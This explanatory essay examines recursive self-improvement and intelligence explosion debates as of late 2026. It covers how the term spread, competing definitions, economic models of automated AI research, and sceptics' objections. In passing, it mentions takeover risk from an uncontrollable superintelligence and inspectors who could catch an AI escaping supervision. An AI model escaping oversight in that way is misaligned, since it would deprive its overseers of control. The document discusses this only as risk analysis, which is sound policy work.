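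Chan and colleagues want governments to make these preparations in advance and activate them as evidence appears, but they concede that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky". MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger beforehand, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. That measure isn't identical to the suggested trigger, but growth that fast could take a company from well below such a trigger to well above it between two annual reports, so quarterly or monthly figures would be much more useful.

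### Is it worth preparing for something so uncertain?

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which people have to buy before a fire starts. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but accept that AI progress could slow and that AI could prove no more important than the personal computer. Even then, they argue, most of their measures would have required few resources.

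Insurance is worth buying partly because the premium is small compared with the value of the house. The same reasoning supports training civil servants or collecting figures, but it applies less strongly to measures that are expensive or hard to reverse. Slowing AI research would delay medical treatments, and sabotaging a harmless project could start a war.

Some critics think most of these preparations address the wrong problem. They argue that rules for asteroid mining will be useless if an uncontrollable superintelligence takes over, so nearly all the available effort should go into preventing takeover or stopping anyone from building superintelligence at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse call takeover risk neglected, but they don't treat it as certain. Someone who puts the risk at 60% still has a 40% chance of facing the other problems, which justifies concentrating on takeover but not ignoring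 everything else. At 90%, the critics' case is much stronger. Some measures could help with both takeover and the other problems. For example, inspectors who monitor automated research could notice an AI escaping supervision or a company gaining too much power.

An intelligence explosion might be slower or narrower than the name suggests. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could greatly surpass people in mathematics and hacking long before it does in everything else, or that slow experiments and supply chains could limit its effect on technology. Governments would then have more time and could lift restrictions they didn't need. That is a reason to start by requiring companies to report, because the reports would show whether more burdensome measures are necessary. But passing a law and assembling a team of qualified inspectors could take years, so governments can't wait for a clear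 acceleration before starting.

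## Did the words change meaning as they spread, and who objects to them?

Any law that makes companies report on recursive self-improvement has to define it. By late 2026 writers were using the term for everything from an AI that designs its own successor to an AI that helps programmers write code.

### How far the words have spread

Research papers provide the best count of the phrase's use. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found 173 papers on the archive arXiv, up to 17 October 2026, with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Only 20 predate 2026, and 106 appeared from 1 September onwards. Researchers posted about six such papers a month from January to August, then more than two a day, roughly 12 times the earlier rate. Conference deadlines may have bunched some papers together, but probably not enough to explain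 the jump.

The count measures how often researchers use the label, not how much they work on the subject. In April 2025 Setlur, Kang and colleagues ran a workshop called *Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision* at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2026 the conference hosted a workshop on overlapping ground, this time with "recursive" in the title. ICLR 2026 Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 110 papers, including one on agents that make academic presentations more attractive. (Field and colleagues, in their interview study, mistakenly place this workshop at ICML, another large conference.)

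The press picked up the terms during the same year. In January, the Axios headline *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) promoted the idea without the jargon. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from June, reports that "recursive self-improvement" "erupted on social media" after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. In July, Schlak (2026) used Yudkowsky's sound effect, "foom", in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article for the German newsmagazine *Der Spiegel*.

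Web search figures would measure public interest more directly, but they can be misleading. The LessWrong post *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* points out that Google's index of searches for those two terms jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and dropped back the next day. Public interest rarely rises and falls that abruptly, so the jump may reflect a change in Google's data.

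### Why the terms caught on

Better models are the most obvious explanation, but only a partial one. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude wrote less than 5% of Anthropic's code before the company previewed its programming tool, Claude Code, and 80% by May 2026. Once a model writes most of the code that goes into its successor, the old argument sounds much less philosophical. But better coding doesn't explain why the argument returned in 2024, before Claude Code existed, or why researchers who already worked on self-improvement began to call it recursive.

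The essays by former insiders fit the earlier date better. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had both worked at OpenAI, so readers could take their forecasts as news from inside the industry. AI researchers noticed them. Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, cite both men's forecasts, and Field and colleagues asked about AI 2027 in their interviews. Yet very few papers in 2024 and 2025 used the term RSI for their subject. Both texts mostly use "intelligence explosion", so a search for RSI would miss some of their influence. Still, they clearly didn't start the rush of papers by themselves.

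There's less evidence that a readable format made the difference. AI 2027's month-by-month story probably helped it reach people who would never look at an economic model. However, one of the most successful replies, *AI as Normal Technology*, is a 15,000-word argument with no plot. A later guide in its authors' newsletter, which has the same name, says the essay quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done.

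Company interest best fits the timing of the rush of papers. After Anthropic's June report, OpenAI wrote that it too saw "early signs" of RSI in its systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab. Richard Socher, who had told Axios in January that he was starting a company to build self-improving AI, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which raised more than $650 million within a few months. The rush began in September, when OpenAI announced its research intern and Amodei called for a slower pace. That much attention and money gives researchers a reason to choose the label.

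We can't tell from timing alone how much of the revival came from the companies' publicity and how much from the progress they were publicising. Most likely, the essays revived the argument in 2024 and 2025, and coding agents then made it believable enough for companies to adopt the term themselves.

### One term, several meanings

Yudkowsky's "seed AI", one early version, is a program that rewrites itself. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* mistakenly attributes this idea to Good.

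In newer usage, "recursive self-improvement" often refers to a company improving itself, which doesn't require any program to edit itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) describes laboratories automating their research and engineering. It forecasts that each laboratory's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

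In its broadest usage, "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) covers almost any AI that helps improve AI. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) uses the term this way when it suggests that RSI may already be under way. The workshop at ICLR (2026) also welcomed work on agents that rewrite their own prompts and robots that adjust their controls from sensor data.

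Three cases show how much the choice of definition matters:

| Case | A program rewrites itself | A company automates its research staff | AI helps with coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes 80% of its developer's code | No, it mostly edits other software | Partly, since people still set goals and check results | Yes |
| A model designs its successor unaided | Not literally, since the successor is a new program | Yes | Yes |
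| Chip-design software produces better chips | No | No, since engineers still run the project | Only if designing hardware counts as coding |

People most often misunderstand each other when discussing the 80% figure. Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that it doesn't amount to genuine RSI because people still choose what the AI should improve and have to check its work. Anthropic's Jack Clark made a similar distinction in October 2025, writing that the industry had AI that "improves bits of the next AI", but not yet self-improving AI.

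Most people would call it recursive self-improvement if a model designed its successor unaided. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) expects the first demonstration to involve a model much less capable than the best, because the best models cost far more and depend on the work of many people.

Chip design shows why a feedback loop isn't enough for an intelligence explosion. Engineers have used software to design chips for decades, and each generation of chips runs the next generation of design software faster. Few people would call that recursive self-improvement, but in 2026 Architect Labs presented Redwood, an AI chip designed by AI, as an early demonstration of it. Chen and colleagues note that the company described an example but didn't measure the improvement loop.

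### Improving the improver

A stricter definition asks whether the process of improvement gets better, whoever or whatever carries it out. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ).

Here X is whatever changes, such as a model or the tools around it, and Φ is the feedback on how well it works. I is the "improver", the procedure that proposes changes and decides which to keep. In ordinary self-improvement, I can stay the same however much X improves, but in RSI the improver also changes, so later rounds can achieve more than earlier ones.

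Under this definition, a model could design its successor without human help and the process still wouldn't be recursive, if the successor were better at mathematics but no better at designing AI. The process could also be recursive with people and AI working as a team. Whether humans take part is therefore a separate question, although many discussions treat the two as the same.

Chen and colleagues checked 173 papers against the stricter standard. Of these, 114 built and tested an improvement loop, and 90 of those called their own system RSI. In 13 of the 90, the system improved something separate from itself. Only 26 claimed to have produced a system that was better at making improvements.

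To test such a claim properly, researchers would give the earlier and later improvers identical copies of a starting system and the same budget, then compare the results. Only four of the 26 papers did this. In three, the later improver did better, and in the fourth the results were mixed. In one of the three, which tested a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to the starting system's score and the updated one added 7.2. So there is some evidence of recursion in the strict sense, but only in small experiments and over very few rounds.

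A rising score isn't enough, because it can come from luck. Suppose a loop tests 99 changes, none of which really helps, and keeps any change that beats the best score so far. If the random errors in the scores are independent, the first change has a 1/2 chance of beating the original, the second has a 1/3 chance of setting a new record, and so on. The loop would keep about

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

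changes on average. Its recorded score would rise each time, while the system got no better.

### What 25 researchers said

The 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of what researchers think. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 took part, and 20 counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research. Academics more often thought it would require conceptual breakthroughs and were more sceptical of explosive growth. One PhD student said anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company staff said their leaders encouraged such conversations.

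Company researchers may be better informed because they see new models first. One said that people inside the laboratories remember which objections from two or four years ago turned out to be false. But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics have the opposite bias, because their culture rewards criticism and they remember decades of failed promises about AI. The interviews can't show which of these effects matters most.

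The figure of 20 out of 25 also cannot be generalised to all AI researchers. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and another ten through recommendations and contacts, including some from MATS, a training programme in AI safety. People who already think about the subject were therefore more likely to be invited, and probably more likely to accept.

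The analysis has weaknesses too. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude helped sort participants' positions for the figures. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use, but the comparable number in the results section is half of the 20 who gave a clear answer. The participants' explanations are more useful than the counts.

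The study is also weak evidence that researchers share a vocabulary. Participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "singularity" in similar ways, but the interviewers gave each of them a definition of "intelligence explosion". Two still disliked the term. Another worried that a ban on self-improvement would be hard to define, because even automatic code optimisation might count.

Press reports can make such findings sound firmer than they are. Semafor wrote that all but two of the 25 people interviewed said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the interviews included doubts about explosive growth, and someone can think an explosion is possible without expecting one.

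### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known alternative to this vocabulary appeared in April 2025, the same month as AI 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to treating AI as "a separate species" in both hopeful and frightening visions of superintelligence. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They use the phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

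Their prediction rests on how slowly people adapt to inventions. When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric power, they gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan on how few people were using reasoning models in 2025. By Altman's figures, less than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and less than 7% of its paying users used these models on a given day.

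At the time, Narayanan said he didn't expect RSI, if it arrived, to be an exception to this pattern. He qualified his position slightly in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote at ICML in Seoul, where he called his framework correct unless there is a "discontinuity". The transcript in AI as Normal Technology gives RSI as an example of what could cause one, but he still wasn't "particularly losing sleep over it".

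His main objection in the keynote is that "RSI" covers very different achievements. A model might suggest changes to its successor's design, test them automatically and keep the ones that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search" (hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training). Or a company's AI might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. A company could describe either as an AI that built its own successor.

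He also argues that RSI doesn't automatically produce human-like AI, an economic transformation or superintelligence. For example, a model that improved its own training wouldn't shorten clinical trials. He compares people who treat these as the same thing to explorers sailing for Hawaii. One name for all the islands is good enough from far away but causes confusion as the ship gets close.

This objection is strong against careless use of the term but weaker against the idea of an intelligence explosion, which could begin before the rest of the economy had changed. Narayanan answers that AI does best when it can check its results. He expects RSI to improve a model's speed and efficiency, which are easy to measure, much more than its creativity.

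*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), published a month later, supports part of this. The experiment gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected the results. Two papers are too few to show what agents can do across AI research as a whole.

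Narayanan's claim that language models seemed "nowhere close" to humanity's great creative insights has held up less well. Genewein and colleagues now cite an AI-built proof that a smooth outside force can make the equations of fluid flow break down in finite time. This success fits his point about verification, because computers can check a formal proof line by line. But finding a proof that mathematicians had missed usually takes the kind of insight he thought AI lacked.

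Other replies concern the essay's appeal. Thompson calls it one of the "best and wisest" pieces he has read about AI, then asks what would happen if the essay is wrong and AI that writes its own code sets off RSI. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain some of its success, but it isn't evidence against the argument. People can also have reasons to want an intelligence explosion.

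The word "normal" has also caused misunderstandings. Genewein and colleagues take the "normal technology" view to mean that AI's effects are "no larger than the internet or smartphones", but Narayanan compares AI to the industrial revolution.

### Is the 2026 usage hype?

Anthropic's June report drew sharper criticism. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said Anthropic was "flirting with the idea of the singularity". He thought AI writing more code showed that it was helpful, not that it had made a great leap.

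Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Anthropic, which also wrote that RSI had not arrived. Giansiracusa, Yang and Anthropic agree that a model writing most of a company's code isn't the same as a model building its successor alone, but they disagree about how likely the first is to lead to the second. The charge of hype fits OpenAI's "early signs" of RSI better, because that phrase suggests that today's coding help is the start of the process.

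The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw some navel-gazing, some marketing and "a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's report. Not everyone who works on self-improving AI expects it soon. Jeff Clune, who has a financial interest in the subject as another co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, told Schlak that he puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

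The AI researcher Nathan Lambert proposed the alternative term "lossy self-improvement" in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that AI is making AI research much easier and is abruptly changing the work of engineers and researchers, but he doesn't expect a fast takeoff. "Lossy" allows for a real feedback loop that weakens with each round, a possibility that "recursive self-improvement" tends to hide.

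## Would automated AI research keep speeding itself up?

Automated AI research might keep speeding itself up, but nobody has measured the feedback loop well enough to be confident. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if the supply of research labour grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Otherwise progress slows, as Lambert expects. Most central estimates favour a speed-up, but they come from a period when people did the research with a growing number of chips. In a software intelligence explosion, AI would do the research with a fixed number of chips.

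### A model of the loop

Suppose a company has automated all its AI research and stops buying chips. Its AI researchers find a way to run the same models on half the computing power, so the company can run twice as many of them. They then look for the next improvement. (The company could use the savings to train smarter researchers instead, but the simplest models treat the two as equivalent.)

The next improvement is harder to find. How much harder depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers are now doing that work, so each doubling takes

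2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At r = 1.5, the work grows 1.59 times and the time shrinks to 0.79 of what it was. At r = 1, the work doubles along with the research force, and the pace stays the same. At r = 0.7, the work grows 2.69 times, so each doubling takes 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four go like this:

| r | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for a 32-fold gain |
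|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 20 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 59 |

Progress accelerates when r is above one and slows when it is below one. With a human team of constant size, progress would slow in all three cases. Even at r = 1.5, the team's second doubling would take nine and a half months and its third would take fifteen.

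If taken literally, the top row leads to infinitely many doublings within 29 months. Nobody expects that, because r has to fall below one as software approaches its physical limits. The model also leaves out the chips that experiments need, the data, the tasks AI can't do and training time. It assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If they duplicated one another's work, so that doubling their number sped up progress by only 41%, an r of 1.5 would fall to 0.75, and each doubling would take 12% longer than the last.

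The model also leaves out a large gain, the jump in the research force on the day AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. AI agents use roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, about ten times what Aschenbrenner assumed for a person's working day. That would still give OpenAI the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Aschenbrenner argued that such a jump could bring a large one-off gain even if r were below one.

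### Estimating r

The best-known attempt to find out which row of the table applies is a report for Forethought by Eth and Davidson (2025), *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They compared how fast software efficiency and the number of researchers had grown. For example, if efficiency doubles every 15 months and the number of researchers every 20, r is 20 ÷ 15, or about 1.3.

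Efficiency is easier to measure than research effort. Between 2012 and 2017, the computing power needed to run a leading image-recognition system at a given level of accuracy fell by a factor of 18, which means efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Eth and Davidson looked at several areas of machine learning and computer science and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown. The first AI able to fully automate AI research might therefore produce dramatically better AI within months, on the same chips. Most proposed rules at the time were based on computing hardware, and Eth and Davidson worried that such rules would quickly become outdated.

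Chan and colleagues rely mainly on later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in each of three subfields of AI. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last is entirely above one.

The ranges don't cover every source of error. Counting authors misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the size of an automated research force depends on how efficiently they can run one. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make r too low. But the most serious problem seems to be that developers were buying far more chips throughout the period, which could make r too high, as in Aschenbrenner's rough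 calculation.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half?

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. The calculation has four steps:

1. Averaged over the three subfields, doubling research labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^1.40, and doubling efficiency makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^1.01.
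2. With full automation, labour and efficiency double together. Each doubling therefore raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long.
3. A tenfold pace takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
4. At today's pace the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so nine take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

The 1.40 in the first step is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster, whereas economists usually assume that researchers get in each other's way more as their number grows. The version of the model that Ord describes caps the value at one. With a value of one and the same r, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster after 12 doublings, or about 23 months.

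Six extra months hardly matter to a government trying to prepare. The number of doublings matters more. Nine doublings make software about 500 times as efficient and twelve make it about 4,000 times as efficient, but nobody knows whether current methods have that much room for improvement. If r were below one, the software loop would never reach those gains. The true time could also be shorter, because Chan and colleagues assume that progress starts at today's pace, without the initial jump in the research force.

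### Is the loop strong enough today?

All of this begins after AI has taken over the research completely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong the loop already is. The paper examines "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff or chips. Cunningham's employer, METR (2026), says the team chose this term to avoid the confusion over "recursive self-improvement".

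They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, for instance. So far, each extra point has taken roughly 15% more effective compute. If the chips stay fixed, better algorithms have to supply that 15%. With r at about one, finding those algorithms takes about 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a one-point gain in the model makes its developer's research at least 15% more productive.

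Cunningham and colleagues think the recent gain is about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, because 1.09 to the power 16 is about 4. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

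This result depends heavily on its inputs. The r of one assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year once all improvements count. That would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a loop that gains 9% a point would already sustain itself. If engineers are only twice as fast, however, the gain is about 4% a point, too little under either assumption. The paper is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for settling the question. Those numbers include the breakdown of research spending that Chan and colleagues want companies to report.

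### Would the chips run out?

Aschenbrenner thought that automated researchers could work around a shortage of chips by choosing and checking their experiments better. The evidence since then is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of models. Automated researchers would need some of the same chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

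Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. The answer depended on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that a software explosion isn't possible. Better algorithms don't solve this problem by themselves. A method that halves the chips an experiment needs also lets the company train a model that is effectively twice as big, so the experiment has to double in size to stay relevant.

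Researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, which suggests that experiments needn't grow so much. But some discoveries help mainly at large scale. The Transformer, for example, gives much larger gains when developers train it with a lot of compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods for initially training models have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales, but only 1.5-fold at small ones.

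Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula, in which ability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. Suppose a company has 10 units of training compute. Raising the quality of its algorithms from 1 to 10 raises ability from 10 to 100. Raising quality from 10 to 1,000 leaves ability at 100, because the company doesn't have enough chips to use the better algorithms.

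They also give a good reason why the past may mislead. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit the chips they have. A controlled experiment that gave some research teams more staff and others more chips could help settle this, but it would be expensive. Companies could more cheaply ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the people, twice the chips, or both.

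### Data and stubborn tasks

Developers may also run short of data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Letting models practise on problems, as Aschenbrenner expected developers to do, works well for much of AI research, because an agent can test whether a change makes training faster. It works less well in biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive laboratory work.

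The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, whether automated research keeps speeding itself up depends on the kind of data. Filtering existing text better seems to give a one-time gain, but developers can keep creating new practice problems, and AI could help design them.

The tasks that AI can't do limit gains in efficiency as well as in speed. Suppose AI can improve only one step, which makes up half the cost of training a model. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and even making it free cuts the total by only 50%. Some tasks also have little room for improvement. Code that already runs at half a chip's maximum speed can only get twice as fast.

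Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts". A company in the middle of one would see its progress speed up and might mistake this for the start of an intelligence explosion, when it was only completing the easy half of the job.

Such tasks don't have to stop an explosion if AI keeps learning to do them. A 2026 model by Tom Davidson and three economists shows that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle overcome these bottlenecks. But nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate, or how much they will slow the rest of the research.

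An intelligence explosion could also be narrow. AI might rapidly get better at mathematics, programming and designing algorithms, but improve much less at work that is hard to check. Progress might later spread to that work, for example if AI discovered how to make a model learn from very few examples.

### The time it takes to go round

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a larger research force may not be able to shorten that by much. Ord calls the time needed for each round of AI improving AI research the "generation time", and argues that economists have neglected it. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the noise grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because each louder sound has to travel back to the microphone. In AI research, a step can take seconds for a change to the software around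 a model, months for a new model, and decades for a new way of making chips.

The simple model reaches infinity because it assumes that each improvement feeds back instantly. Ord proves that when each round of improvement takes time, growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time per round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks that is very unlikely.

This rules out less than it seems to. Suppose every generation takes three months and an AI with ability A builds a successor with ability A + A². Starting from 1, ability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and over three million in 15 months. It never becomes infinite, but growth that fast would still worry a government.

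Ord finds a less extreme course plausible, in which AI shortens the time between generations to some minimum, and growth then continues at a much faster but steady rate until it nears some limit. If each generation makes software three times as efficient, cutting the generation time from a year to three months raises growth from threefold to 81-fold a year. The limit might be far below perfect intelligence, since even the best possible neural network on the best possible silicon chip could fall well short of it.

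Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model with further training, and by training more efficiently, which lets them reach the same level of ability sooner. Eth and Davidson argue that this could make each round shorter than the last, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

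His paper also makes the curve in AI 2027, on which the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, seem less dramatic. An infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI never fails at the kinds of task in METR's tests, just as an infinite time between failures means only that a machine never breaks down. The AI could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job, and another AI could still be much more capable.

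### More chips after all

Companies would keep buying chips after AI took over their research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two further loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. There's also a financial loop, in which better AI earns more money to buy chips. A software loop with r a little below one could therefore still be part of an explosion, though probably a slower one, because factories take years to build.

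Money and politics could interrupt the supply of chips. Research spending can't grow faster than the economy forever, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### The sceptics

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks today's loop is much too weak to sustain itself. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) calculates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, and he expects progress to be incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that real research is much harder than the tests suggest, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

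Naam cites the economic model of Cunningham and colleagues, but their own rough figures put the loop at more than half the required strength. Their threshold is a 15% gain in research productivity for each point of progress. If the loop were five to ten times too weak, 16 points of progress would have made research only about 30% to 60% more productive, far less than the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported. The smaller gain could still be right, because people often overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster coding speeds up only part of the research.

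Naam also wrote in September that he saw no sign of acceleration. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. This weakens his claim, especially since METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It doesn't undermine his main argument, because the doubling could be a one-off gain.

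A later article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), compares forecasts of time horizons with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, one common extrapolation gives horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratio is more than 110 for both companies. If the gap were constant, the forecast horizons would only arrive later. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. A few months of data from one company isn't much evidence, but if the gap keeps widening, it will be a serious problem for anyone who predicts automated research from test results.

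Narayanan objects that delegating tasks to AI doesn't automate them, that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process, and that automating the whole process needn't speed up progress. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that their users are better off. He argues that in science, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because people who use similar models end up with similar ideas. He expects people to keep doing the essential work between tasks, which can't be handed over because it is too hard to define.

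AI research may be easier to automate than the jobs Narayanan has in mind. Chan and colleagues note that it happens mostly on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is the work that AI companies know best and have the strongest motive to automate. Narayanan's bottleneck also lasts only as long as AI can't do the work between tasks. He thinks the bottleneck is worth protecting to keep humans in control, and that a fully closed loop would be a better target for regulation than computing power. These views make sense only if companies might otherwise close the loop.

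Lambert argues in Interconnects that the more agents and chips a company uses on a problem, the more of their work is wasted or repeats what others have done. He also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. In the model, repeated work could lower r from 1.5 to 0.75, as in the earlier example. The averages that Chan and colleagues use suggest that human researchers don't have this problem, but copies of one AI model probably think more alike than people do.

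Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, adds that San Francisco's competitive culture amplifies every worry about AI, and that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive when predicted. That's a reason to distrust confident dates, but it's weak evidence about how strongly automated AI research would speed itself up.

An older objection is to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines that design machines. According to a post from CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, designing machines may be like playing chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. If intelligence improved at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm, it would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

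Good's "unquestionably" was certainly too strong, but the comparison with chess depends on the scale used. Ord points out that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo, the usual rating system. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, and the odds themselves have improved exponentially. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so a curve that seems to flatten on one measure may be rising steeply on another.

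### A change of mind, and a debate

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months (Patel, 2026). He thinks automated research would then produce so much progress in one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

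He changed his mind mainly because AI had improved so fast in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics. Comparing AI research to these fields is reasonable for work that agents can test quickly, like making a model run faster. The comparison is weaker for new model designs, which may take a large and expensive training run to test. AI's success in mathematics is therefore better evidence for a narrow acceleration than for Patel's forecast about every field.

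One reader replied that he used AI all day in a real job and saw nothing of the kind. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, largely accepts the observation. He has argued for a year and a half that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. He still thinks it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office jobs. AI research could be an exception, but his forecast also depends on the automated researchers solving the learning problem.

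Later that month, Patel hosted a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Patel (2026) reports in his summary, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Cunningham and colleagues cite him among those who think a lack of high-quality data could hold AI back.

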